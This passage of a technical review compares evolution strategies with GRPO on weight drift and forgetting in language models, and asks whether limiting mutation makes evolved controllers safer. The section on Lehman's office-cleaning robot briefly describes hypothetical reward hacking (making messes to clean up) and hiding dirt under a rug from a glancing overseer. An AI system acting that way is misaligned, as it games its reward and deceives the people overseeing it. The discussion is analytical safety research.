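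Small populations are therefore less attractive than they appear from reward alone. Ba and colleagues found that larger models could learn with fewer offspring. With Qwen2.5-3B, for example, training with 16 offspring gave almost the same reward after 300 updates as training with 64. But under the law, using 16 instead of 64 would double the random distance.

A pull towards the original weights would limit the distance however long the run lasts. In the four-task setting, moving the parent back by 1% of its displacement at every update would hold the random distance at about 62. But on a steady slope it would also cap the useful movement at 0.075, which ES without the pull can reach in 100 updates. Without the pull, 400 updates at a quarter of the step size would give the same useful movement with a random distance of about 43. A pull is therefore better suited to runs with no fixed end than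 to getting the most learning from a given amount of drift.

A KL penalty could limit changes in behaviour without doing much to limit the distance moved in weight space, because it wouldn't constrain weights that don't affect the outputs it compares.

Ba and colleagues suggest studying whether updating fewer parameters would reduce harmful drift under ES. *Hyper-ES* takes this idea further by using short GRPO runs to find useful directions and evolution only to combine them. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the program divides the training problems into ten groups and makes seven GRPO updates on each, producing ten candidate changes to the model. These runs use LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights.

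The program then searches for the best combination using CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also adapts the shape of its search distribution. For each of 48 parts of the network, it chooses how heavily to weight each of the 10 candidate changes and what share of that change's entries to drop at random. That gives 48 × 10 × 2 = 960 numbers to optimise instead of about half a billion weights. The program scores each combination on 600 validation problems.

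The table gives average accuracy in percent on four sets of arithmetic problems for the Qwen models and on three mathematics benchmarks for the DeepSeek model. The middle column shows the results of applying CMA-ES directly to the LoRA matrices.

| Model | GRPO with LoRA | CMA-ES with LoRA | Hyper-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 56.23 | 52.76 | 57.13 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73.51 | 72.03 | 74.26 |
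| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 70.39 | 69.63 | 70.97 |

Hyper-ES beat GRPO by less than one percentage point on each model, while using about 10% fewer training samples in its gradient updates. Its performance depends mostly on the directions that GRPO supplies. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, average accuracy fell to 47.58% when the researchers replaced those directions with random ones, but only to 55.92% when they kept the directions and replaced CMA-ES with a coarse grid search. A small search space therefore has to contain useful changes for the search to work well.

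These results measure accuracy, not how far Hyper-ES moves a model. Hyper-ES should avoid most of the diffusion, because it can only combine changes that GRPO has already found and drop parts of them. But it loses one of the main attractions of ES, because it needs backward passes to find the directions and its peak memory use is about the same as a GRPO run with LoRA.

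## What language models lose as they drift

Research teams disagree about how much the random movement under an evolution strategy (ES) damages a language model's other abilities.

### A loss that outlasts the learning

Abdi and colleagues found the clearest damage when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and tested saved versions of it on HellaSwag, a benchmark where a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short passage. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable under GRPO, but under ES it kept falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off at about 200 updates, and ended about 10% below its best value.

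The loss continued after the model stopped learning Countdown. Random movement also continues after learning stops, so the timing suggests that it, rather than the learning, caused the loss.

Abdi and colleagues blame the size of the ES changes and the number of weights they affect. They may be right, but a single run can't show it, because the distance moved, the number of updates and the divergence from the original model all rise together while HellaSwag scores fall. The experiment covered only one model, one training task and one test of older abilities. The GRPO runs also included a small KL penalty, which the ES runs lacked.

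### Four tasks in a row

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* tests more broadly, with no KL penalty on either method. After each of the four training tasks, it tests the model on two benchmarks that were not used in training. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. The table gives accuracy in percent.

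| Stage | MMLU, ES | MMLU, GRPO | IFEval, ES | IFEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.5 | 77.5 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| After Countdown | 77.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| After mathematics | 76.2 | 77.5 | 82.6 | 80.6 |
| After chemistry | 74.6 | 78.0 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| After BoolQ | 73.8 | 78.3 | 81.9 | 78.4 |

On MMLU, ES lost 3.7 points and GRPO gained 0.8. The ES loss amounts to about 520 questions, far more than the choice of questions could explain. On IFEval, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3, but those changes amount to 12 more prompts for ES and 7 fewer for GRPO, which could easily be chance. The MMLU result is stronger, though the published scores don't include the spread across seeds.

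After Countdown, both models scored 77.0 on MMLU, although the ES model had moved 87 times as far, and their scores diverged only later. If random movement causes the damage, the loss should grow roughly with the square of the distance, and so in proportion to the number of updates. Linear growth to the final figure would give losses of 0.9, 1.9, 2.8 and 3.7 points after the four stages. The actual losses were 0.5, 1.3, 2.9 and 3.7, which is fairly close given that the training task changed every 100 updates.

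Models trained with ES also lost some of what they had just learned. Averaged over three seeds, Countdown accuracy under ES fell from 74.5% after the first stage to 64.9% after the last, although the final figure had a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Under GRPO, it rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% under GRPO.

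The researchers also moved the original model in a straight line along the total change made by ES, the total change made by GRPO, and random directions. On the held-out benchmarks, the ES direction and the random directions did similar damage at similar distances. This is the best evidence that the random part of the ES movement causes the loss. The GRPO direction did more damage per unit of distance, so the same weight distance doesn't imply the same damage for the two methods. But GRPO stops after such a short distance that little of this damage shows in the trained model.

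### Runs that lost little

Ba and colleagues found much less damage. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on five other tasks: common-sense questions, questions that combine several facts, Countdown, graduate-level science, and short programming problems. The table gives the average change in percentage points. With 32 attempts, a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

| Model | ES, one attempt | GRPO, one attempt | ES, 32 attempts | GRPO, 32 attempts |
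|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.4 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

ES kept these abilities largely intact. GRPO did better on all three models with one attempt, but ES did better on all three with 32. Ba and colleagues argue that GRPO narrows a model to fewer ways of solving a problem, which improves its first attempt but leaves it fewer alternatives. The fourth model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was trained on harder mathematics. With one attempt, its average on four non-mathematical benchmarks rose from 42.9% to 44.0% under ES and to 45.6% under GRPO.

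Averages can hide losses on single tasks. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on the questions that combine several facts fell from 27.6% to 24.9% under ES, and by almost the same amount under GRPO. The benchmarks didn't include HellaSwag or MMLU, so the results don't directly contradict the two studies that found losses.

Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier loss on HellaSwag to overfitting. Abdi and colleagues trained on the same 200 problems throughout, whereas the models in the newer study saw each problem only once or twice. A model that adapts too closely to a few problems might well lose ability elsewhere.

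But in both studies that found losses, models trained with GRPO on equally small sets kept their scores on HellaSwag and MMLU. A small training set is therefore not enough to cause the damage, though it might be in combination with ES. The results for random directions are even harder to explain by overfitting, because a random direction contains no information about the training problems.

Ba and colleagues did not isolate the effect of training set size, because they also took smaller steps than Abdi and colleagues, with α at 0.00025 instead of 0.0005. The square-root law gives an estimate of how much this matters. The typical change in a single weight after T updates is α√(T/N), whatever the size of the model. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, so two passes in batches of 64 take about 234 updates. The harder set has about 40,000, and one pass takes about 630. The table compares the studies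 on this basis, in order of distance.

| ES run | Updates | Typical change per weight | Change on held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues, three models on GSM8K | about 234 | 0.0007 | −0.5 to +1.4 points, five tasks |
| Ba and colleagues, DeepSeek model | about 630 | 0.0011 | +1.1 points, four tasks |
| *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, first task | 100 | 0.0014 | −0.5 points, MMLU |
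| Abdi and colleagues, Countdown | 500 | 0.0020 | about −10%, HellaSwag |
| *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, all four tasks | 400 | 0.0027 | −3.7 points, MMLU |

The runs that lost little had moved the least. The GSM8K models ended about as far from their starting points as the Countdown model was after 55 of its 500 updates. The studies' results may therefore conflict less than they seem to, because ES may do little harm when a model moves a short distance and more when it moves further. The comparison is rough because the models and benchmarks differ, and the run that moved furthest didn't lose the most.

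Researchers could separate overfitting from random movement by repeating the 500-update Countdown run with every reward replaced by a random number. The model would still move about as far as before, but it would have nothing to learn or overfit to. If its HellaSwag score still fell by 10%, random movement would be enough to explain the loss.

### Change per stage and total change

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* also measures KL divergence between models' outputs on test questions from all four tasks. It compares the model after each stage with both the model before that stage and the original, which directly shows how changes in behaviour accumulate.

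For Countdown under ES, the median divergences of the four stages are 0.200, 0.162, 0.075 and 0.086 nats, which add up to 0.52. The mean divergence from the original model at the end is 0.55. To compare means with means, we can calculate the mean for each stage, because there were only three seeds and the paper lists the median, smallest and largest values. The stage means add up to 0.53.

The table gives the same comparison for all four sets of test questions, using means throughout.

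| Test questions | ES, stages added up | ES, from original | GRPO, stages added up | GRPO, from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Mathematics | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Chemistry | 2.46 | 2.01 | 1.42 | 1.28 |
| BoolQ | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1.77 | 0.19 |

In most rows, the total is close to the sum, as it would be for small steps between Gaussians in unrelated directions. If the four Countdown stages had all pushed the outputs in the same direction, the same rule would give a total of about 2.0 nats instead of 0.55. So training on a series of different tasks did not make the changes compound. They might compound in a long run on one task, because selection then keeps pushing in the same direction.

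GRPO on BoolQ is the exception: its total is about a ninth of the sum. In one seed, training on chemistry shifted the model's BoolQ answers by 4.43 nats. The next stage, training on BoolQ itself, brought the answers close to the original model's again, yet the measured shift for that stage was at most 0.32 nats in any seed.

The measured distance back can be so much smaller because the researchers weighted each output by how often the newer model produces it. The distance is very large when a model starts writing text its predecessor would almost never have written. It is small when the model returns to ordinary answers, provided the drifted model still gave those answers a reasonable probability. A per-generation limit based on this measure would therefore restrict the drift much more than the return.

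Results also vary widely between seeds. During the chemistry stage under ES, the model's chemistry answers shifted by 0.11 nats in one seed, 1.10 in another and 3.06 in the third. The chemistry row in particular is therefore a poor basis for predicting a fourth run.

### Changes outside the trained task

ES might disturb other tasks more than GRPO does, since it moves weights that have nothing to do with the reward. To test this, the researchers divided the average divergence on the three untrained tasks by the divergence on the trained task. The ratio would be 0 if only the trained task changed, and 1 if the others changed just as much on average.

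The ratio averaged 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO, with standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.11 across the three seeds. The difference is only about 1.25 times its standard error, so the averages alone can't establish that the methods differ. If we instead average the divergences over seeds before dividing, the ratios become 0.35 and 0.31, mostly because the one GRPO run with the large BoolQ shift then gets much more weight.

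The individual medians are better evidence. Each of the four stages has three untrained tasks, and the median shift was larger under ES in all 12 comparisons. Training on mathematics, for example, shifted Countdown answers by a median of 0.162 nats under ES and 0.008 under GRPO. So a typical ES run does disturb other tasks more than a typical GRPO run, although an occasional GRPO run can disturb one badly.

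A larger shift isn't necessarily a loss, because KL divergence counts both corrected mistakes and new ones as change. When ES trained on mathematics, the model's chemistry answers moved by an average of 0.62 nats, and its chemistry accuracy rose from 64.4% to 69.5%. When ES later trained on BoolQ, the Countdown answers moved by only 0.07 nats, but Countdown accuracy fell by nearly eight points.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

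*Evolution Strategies at Scale* nevertheless treats low KL divergence as a sign that a model has kept its abilities. Its experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B to give shorter answers, with a reward that depended only on how close each answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. Each setting had four runs of 1,000 updates. Mean divergence from the original model was 0.27 and 0.81 nats for two ES settings, and between 0.86 and 1.59 nats for four GRPO settings. The ES settings used no KL penalty. Three of the GRPO settings used one, but the GRPO setting without it had the lowest mean divergence of the four. That comparison is unreliable because the results leave out runs that exploited the reward, and the remaining runs varied a lot.

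The result shows that ES can change outputs on a single task less than GRPO does. The same was true in the first stage of the four-task experiment, where the change on Countdown was 0.21 nats for ES and 0.38 for GRPO. The result is weaker evidence about other abilities because, as Abdi and colleagues point out, the study did not evaluate how well ES preserves them. With 30 offspring and 1,000 updates, the typical change per weight estimated from the square-root law is 0.0029 for one ES setting and 0.0043 for the other, both larger than in any run in the earlier table. If distance matters as much as those runs suggest, general ability could have suffered even though the answers to short questions barely changed.

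The main evidence that KL divergence predicts forgetting comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). They found that a model forgets more the further its outputs move from the original model's, measured on the data for the new task. This would let developers estimate the damage to old abilities without testing them.

Later results are mixed. *GFT* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on mathematics in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers, caused the largest KL divergence and clear losses on other benchmarks, while GRPO caused little of either. That fits the claim, but comparing a few methods can't separate the effect of KL divergence from that of their other differences.

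*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tests the claim more directly. It uses several training methods to teach two models, of 7 and 8 billion weights, new material from two datasets, then compares each model's KL divergence on the training data with how far its scores fell on IFEval and on mathematics. On one dataset, larger divergence was moderately correlated with more forgetting. On the other, BioASQ, models that diverged more tended to lose less of their ability to follow instructions. Each correlation rests on only six points, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and the test can neither confirm nor refute the claim.

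Abdi and colleagues checked the claim on their own runs. HellaSwag accuracy fell as KL divergence rose under ES, but stayed stable over a broader range of divergence under GRPO. The same KL divergence can therefore accompany a loss of accuracy under ES but not under GRPO.

Experiments that deliberately limit KL divergence are more informative than correlations. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports severe forgetting in standard LoRA fine-tuning. A strong KL penalty almost eliminated the forgetting but also stopped nearly all new learning. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, the models forgot substantially less than under standard fine-tuning and learned the new task slightly better. The best results came from combining the penalty with replay, which mixes text resembling the original training data into the new data.

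*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) applied the penalty to the replayed text, so the model had to keep its old predictions on old material. This prevented forgetting better than training on that text again. The paper defines forgetting as a change in outputs on earlier data, so this result partly follows from the definition. Still, the method measures change on text that uses the old abilities, which a penalty on new-task data can do only indirectly.

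### Weight distance or output distance

Output distance is the better predictor overall, mainly because weight distance is a very poor one when comparing models trained by different methods. At the end of the four-task experiment, the ES model's weights had moved 94 times as far as the GRPO model's, but its outputs on Countdown questions had diverged only about 1.3 times as much. After the first task, the weight distances differed 87-fold, but the models showed no difference on MMLU.

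Weight distance is more useful for comparing ES runs with one another. Random movement seems to cause much of the damage, so developers can use the distance that the square-root law predicts to roughly estimate how much damage to expect, but not which abilities will suffer.

Output distance can detect the loss of an ability, but only if it is measured on tasks that use that ability. In the Llama run, average KL divergence from the original model across the four tasks was 0.85 nats under ES and 1.04 under GRPO, so ES wrongly appears to have kept more. On Countdown questions alone, the divergence was 0.17 under ES and 0.10 under GRPO, and ES was the method that lost Countdown accuracy. Even on those questions, the original model is a poor reference, because it got only about 2% of the answers right. To detect the loss of a skill learned during training, a program has to compare the model with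 the version that had just learned it, and it still has to measure accuracy to tell loss from improvement.

None of the ES runs limited how much behaviour could change in an update. GRPO has a similar restraint, since it clips the ratio between new and old probabilities. The ES results are therefore a baseline for testing a per-generation limit, and they suggest how tight it would have to be. Countdown training under ES changed the outputs on Countdown by 0.21 nats in 100 updates, or about 0.002 nats per update if the changes simply add up. If these divergences are comparable with TRPO's, a cap of 0.01 nats would hardly ever have shortened an update during that stage, and the model would have drifted just as far.

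## Whether limiting change makes evolved networks safer

Losing an ability can make a network less useful without making it harmful, as when a language model forgets some chemistry. But a robot that forgets to stop at the top of the stairs can hurt someone.

Lehman, who was first author on the 2018 safe mutation paper, discusses accidents of this kind in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*. His main example is an evolved office-cleaning robot, and he sorts what could go wrong into five problems, following a list by Amodei and colleagues. The robot may break a vase because its reward ignores vases (negative side effects), or make messes to earn reward for cleaning them up (reward hacking). If a person can only glance at the room, it may hide the dirt under a rug (scalable oversight). It may do damage while it is still learning (safe exploration), or meet a situation unlike any in its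 training (distributional shift).

Lehman mentions the 2018 mutation operators only under safe exploration, which seems the right place for them. Side effects, reward hacking and poor oversight mostly come from what the reward measures, and limiting mutation doesn't change the reward.

### How far a parent's test results carry over

Suppose a robot's controller passes 1,000 tests. An offspring whose outputs are almost the same in those tests should pass most of them too, provided the parent passed with some margin. A robot that clears a wall by 30 centimetres can tolerate a small change in steering, but one that clears it by a centimetre might hit it.

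For networks that sample their actions from a probability distribution, limiting the KL divergence from parent to offspring in a given state also limits how often the offspring can take a harmful action that the parent never takes in that state. If the offspring takes the action with probability q, the divergence is at least −ln(1 − q), so a limit of 0.01 nats keeps q to at most about 1%.

The parent's tests are therefore good evidence that the offspring will rarely act harmfully in that state, but weaker evidence that it is safe. If it faces the same choice 100 times, with a 1% risk each time, the chance of at least one harmful action is 63%. The next generation can change by the same amount again, so the evidence also weakens with each generation.

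### Fewer sudden failures

The evidence that gradient-scaled mutation (SM-G) prevents sudden failures is fairly good. Lehman and colleagues took 57 solutions to the parity task, 40 evolved with SM-G and 17 with blind mutation. They mutated each solution 50 times with every operator and measured how much performance it kept. SM-G preserved significantly more, whichever operator had evolved the solution (p < 0.001). So SM-G's mutations were less disruptive, and the result doesn't depend on SM-G having evolved more robust solutions.

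Limiting change could matter a good deal for robots. Lehman describes a robot that learns to walk in simulation and then continues to evolve in the real world, where any mutation might make it fall and damage itself. On the simulated Ant, proximal mutation lowered offspring's reward far less than Gaussian mutation did. Reward doesn't measure physical damage directly, but a robot that falls over usually loses reward.

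Even a low failure rate produces many failures over a long run. A robot that tests 30 offspring per generation runs 3,000 trials in 100 generations. If 20% of offspring fall without a limit on behavioural change and 1% fall with one, the limit reduces the number of falls from 600 to 30. This is a large improvement for a robot on a padded floor, but 30 falls are far too many for a robot that works beside people.

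A limit can also slow a harmful trend, which gives people more chances to notice it. In the model with one trait, halving the mutation size halves the speed of the trend, so a dangerous level takes 40 generations to reach instead of 20. Someone who tests the network every ten generations can then check it three times before that point instead of once.

The extra checks help only if they measure harm directly or compare the network with a fixed earlier version, because a comparison with the parent would show the same small change every time, however far the network's behaviour had moved in total. Generations also have no fixed duration. In a fast simulation, 20 extra generations could pass in minutes, so the program would need to run the checks itself and stop evolving the network when one failed.

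### An average can hide a dangerous state

Divergence is an average, so a mean of 0.01 over 1,000 recorded states could come from a squared change of 10 in one state and no change in the other 999. If a single output accounted for that change, it would move by about 3.2. Limiting the average therefore doesn't prevent a large change in a state where safety matters, such as one in which the robot sees a person.

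One remedy is to limit the largest change instead of the mean. With a cap of 0.01 on every state, no output could change by more than 0.1 in any of them. However, the most sensitive state would then limit the size of every mutation, even if nothing dangerous can happen there. A designer who knows which states are dangerous can avoid this by applying the strict limit only to those.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) did something close to this in *SafeAdapt*, using controllers trained by gradients. In Frozen Lake, one of their grid worlds, an agent must cross a 4 × 4 grid without falling into a hole. After the agent had learned one layout, they trained it on a second and checked whether it could still cross the first safely.

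One method starts with a list of every state in which some action can lead to danger, together with the safe actions in each state. It then calculates a range around the original value of each weight. As long as every weight stays within its range, the controller's most probable action is certain to be safe in every listed state. After each training step, the program moves any weight that has left its range back to the edge.

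The certificate requires the safe actions to have a combined probability above M/(1 + M), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. With three safe actions and one unsafe action, the threshold is 75%. At least one safe action then has a probability above 25% and the unsafe action has a probability below 25%, so the most probable action is safe.

The table compares this with ordinary PPO and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that were important for the first task. The figures are averages over ten seeds, measured after training on the second layout.

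| Method | Dangerous states handled safely, first layout | Safe runs, first layout | Reward, first layout | Reward, second layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Under PPO, the agent still chose safely in 88% of the dangerous states, but only 10% of its runs were safe, evidently because the states it got wrong were on its usual path. In the other grid world, where the agent must avoid poisoned apples, the PPO and EWC agents each chose unsafely in about 7% of the dangerous states, yet every run was safe. In both cases, the share of dangerous states handled safely was a poor guide to the share of safe runs.

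PPO already discourages large changes in any single update, but the agent on Frozen Lake lost its safe behaviour despite this soft limit. It kept that behaviour under a hard limit on how far it could move from a fixed reference.

The hard limit works only under conditions that few real tasks meet. The task must have a finite number of states, someone must be able to label the unsafe actions, and the controller must always take its most probable action. The guarantee covers only the first layout, and the calculation becomes looser in deeper networks, which shrinks the permitted ranges. But the calculation depends only on the weights, so a program could also apply it to mutated offspring.

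### States missing from the record

Even a cap on the largest change applies only to the recorded states. This is a particular problem for SM-G, because it makes its largest changes to weights that had little effect in those states. Lehman and colleagues write that a less sensitive weight "can thus safely be mutated more severely", which holds for the recorded states but not necessarily for others.

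In the two-weight example, the output was 10a + 0.1b, where we can think of 10 and 0.1 as inputs that the weights a and b multiply. Suppose the second input comes from a smoke sensor that read almost zero throughout the parent's trials. Then there is a fire, and both inputs are 10. The table shows what happens to the output if we scale each safe mutation to change the output by 0.1 in the recorded state.

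| Mutation | Change in a | Change in b | Output change, recorded state | Output change, both inputs at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 2.0 |
| SM-R | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| SM-G | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.05 |
| SM-G with a minimum sensitivity of 1 | 0.0091 | 0.091 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The SM-G and SM-R offspring look equally close to their parent in the recorded state, but in the fire the SM-G offspring's output changes about 25 times as much as the SM-R offspring's. It even changes more than the output of the blind offspring, which looked much further from the parent in the recorded state.

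Setting a minimum sensitivity, or floor, reduces the damage. With a floor of 1, the change in behaviour in the fire falls from 5.05 to 1.0, but b moves by only 0.091 instead of 0.5, so the search explores it more slowly. With a floor of 10, both weights count as equally sensitive, and SM-G makes the same mutation as SM-R. The right balance between exploration and caution depends on states that nobody has recorded. The floor of 0.01 in the code for *ERL-Re²* would make no difference here, because b's sensitivity is 0.1.

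SM-R isn't safe in every such case either. If both inputs had been 0.1 in the recorded state, SM-R would have lengthened the mutation to (0.5, 0.5) to reach its target, and the output in the fire would have changed by 10. A true upper limit would not have lengthened the mutation, and the output would have changed by 2.

Recording a wider range of states addresses the cause. If the record contains the original state and the fire in equal numbers, SM-G-ABS raises b's sensitivity from 0.1 to 5.05. Scaled to a mean divergence of 0.01, the same mutation changes the output in the fire by only about 0.13. If the fire is only one in a hundred recorded states, the change is about 0.96, because averaging dilutes the fire's contribution. Rare dangerous states therefore need extra weight in the sample.

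A program can record how the parent network responds to a rare event, such as a fire, by feeding it an invented input and storing the output. It is hard to know which inputs to invent. Lehman suggests using evolution to search for situations that expose hidden flaws in a network, as other researchers had done with images that fool vision systems. A similar search could look for inputs on which the parent's and offspring's outputs differ most, but someone would still have to judge which network behaved better.

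### Inherited faults and faster search

A limit on change preserves a parent's faults along with its abilities. Starting from a well-tested parent helps, but tests can miss faults, and the limit slows the repair of any found later. Under a cap of 0.01 nats per generation, a policy that takes a harmful action half the time needs about ten generations to cut that to 1%, even if every generation moves in the right direction. A program could lift the limit for changes that fix a known fault, but it would then need a way to recognise harm.

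Safe mutation also helps evolution find solutions sooner, including unwanted ones. Lehman recalls Karl Sims's attempts in the 1990s to evolve simulated creatures that walk. Sims rewarded forward motion, and evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over or somersaulted forwards. A more efficient mutation operator would probably find that trick earlier. If blind mutation needed 40,000 evaluations to find an exploit and SM-G needed 20,000, a run of 30,000 evaluations would find it only with SM-G.

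A strict limit on behavioural change can block exploits that a lineage could reach only by a large jump, because the smaller steps towards them earn poor reward. The limit rules out the jump, and selection eliminates the networks in between. It does not block exploits that a lineage can reach by steady improvement, which are the ones selection leads to most reliably.

This objection also weakens the argument that a limit gives people more time to notice a trend. It does if it slows the search, but researchers mostly use safe mutation to speed the search up.

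### A limit on expected harm

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set a limit on harm itself. The designer assigns a cost to unsafe events and chooses a maximum, d, for the expected total cost, J_C. Later costs count for less, by a factor of γ for each time step. Each update then solves

maximise predicted reward, subject to predicted J_C ≤ d and average KL ≤ δ

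As in TRPO, the KL limit keeps the predictions reliable, which here include the estimate of harm. A separate limit, d, sets how much harm is acceptable. If a bad estimate pushes the policy so far over d that no update within the KL limit can bring it back to d or below, the next update ignores reward and only reduces harm.

Achiam and colleagues also prove how bad one update can be:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

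ε_C is the cost-advantage term. It is the largest amount, in any state, by which choosing actions with the new policy instead of the old one changes the expected future cost. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the square root is about 0.141 and (1 − γ)² is 0.0001, so the cost can exceed the limit by about 1,400 times ε_C.

This guarantee is very loose. If every unsafe time step counts as 1, the total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), or 100, so the formula rules out nothing unless ε_C is below about 0.07. Reducing the factor from 1,400 to 1 would take a KL limit of about 0.000000005 nats. Closer policies tend to have a smaller ε_C, which tightens the guarantee. But ε_C depends on the worst state, while the KL limit applies to the average, so one rare state can keep ε_C high.

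The same theorem implies that a single update with a KL limit and no cost limit can raise the cost by at most about 1,500 times ε_C, which is hardly worse than with a cost limit. The cost limit helps mainly over many updates, because it keeps the bound starting from d. Without it, each increase starts from the previous policy's cost, so the increases can add up.

Constrained policy optimization also works much better in practice than its guarantee suggests. The researchers trained a simulated point, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. In one task, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but incurred a cost when it left a narrower safe area. In another, it had to collect apples and avoid bombs. The method kept the average cost close to the limit. TRPO, which limited only the KL divergence of each update, learned behaviour that exceeded the limit.

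The designers chose tasks in which the highest reward requires unsafe behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often this is true of other tasks. But it is direct evidence that small updates don't stop a policy from becoming unsafe when unsafe behaviour earns more reward.

Subtracting the cost from the reward was less reliable. With the four-legged robot on the circle task, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, while with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

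A cost limit applies to an average, so it can permit a rare disaster. In experiments by Marchesini and colleagues, constrained methods did not reliably stay within their limits, and they often earned little reward. The program also has to estimate the cost, usually from unsafe events that have already happened. Lehman points out that a cleaning robot may have to break a vase before it can learn that breaking vases is bad.

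Lehman suspects that safe exploration is impossible without some human oversight. He argues that to identify what is unsafe, a system needs an accurate model of the world that includes catastrophes, labelled data on the causes of danger, or an overseer who steps in. A limit on change requires none of these, so it is easy to apply but can't distinguish safer offspring from more dangerous ones.

### Studies that count harmful outcomes

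To settle whether limiting mutation reduces harm, researchers would have to evolve networks with and without the limit and compare the number of harmful outcomes. A search of work on robots and other control tasks found no study that does this.

Marchesini and Amato (2022), in *Safety-Informed Mutations for Evolutionary Deep Reinforcement Learning*, come fairly close to testing this. They applied the same mutation operator as Marchesini and colleagues to a PPO agent, with sensitivities calculated from unsafe states. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints and on a small wheeled robot that navigates indoors, with ten seeds each. The agent ended with a lower safety cost than plain PPO in both tasks, but it also earned less reward on the wheeled robot.

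Marchesini and Amato conclude that the mutation operator alone is enough to steer agents towards safer behaviour. However, their program replaces the agent only when a mutant has a lower cost and at least as much reward. That rule could also reduce the cost under blind mutation, if some mutants happened to be safer. Without a run that combines blind mutation with the same rule, we cannot tell how much the operator contributed.

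The earlier study by Marchesini and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because both versions it compared scaled their mutations. They differed in which states the program used to compute sensitivities. Both methods also test their mutants in simulation, where a bad mutant can't hurt anybody.

*SafeAdapt* compares training with and without a limit, but it uses gradient-trained agents and a limit designed around known dangers. It is therefore better evidence for certified safe regions than for keeping a network's behaviour close to its parent's.

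*Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (2020) tests a different safeguard by directly counting how often an agent enters hazardous zones. The agent learns to reach targets while a slowly changing "instinct" component redirects its risky actions. Over 20 repetitions, it entered these zones an average of 0.05 times, compared with 75.9 for ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed the instinct, the average rose to 8.6.

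A version trained without any instinct had even fewer violations, at 0.03, but it did not get close to its targets. An agent can stay out of danger by not doing its job, so violation counts mean little without a measure of performance. The experiment also suggests another use for stability, in which an evolutionary program could mutate the controller freely while leaving a separate, well-tested safeguard unchanged.

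Lehman suggests that direct evidence is scarce partly because researchers build safeguards around their own robots and rarely consider a broken robot worth publishing. He proposes evolving networks in gradually changing environments and comparing methods by how many catastrophic failures occur along the way.

Such an experiment could test blind and limited mutation, each with and without a penalty for harm during selection. It should count failures among the offspring separately from failures of the final network, because limiting mutation could easily reduce failures among the offspring without making the final network fail less. It should also compare final networks that earn equal reward. Otherwise, a limit that only slowed learning could appear to have made the network safer.
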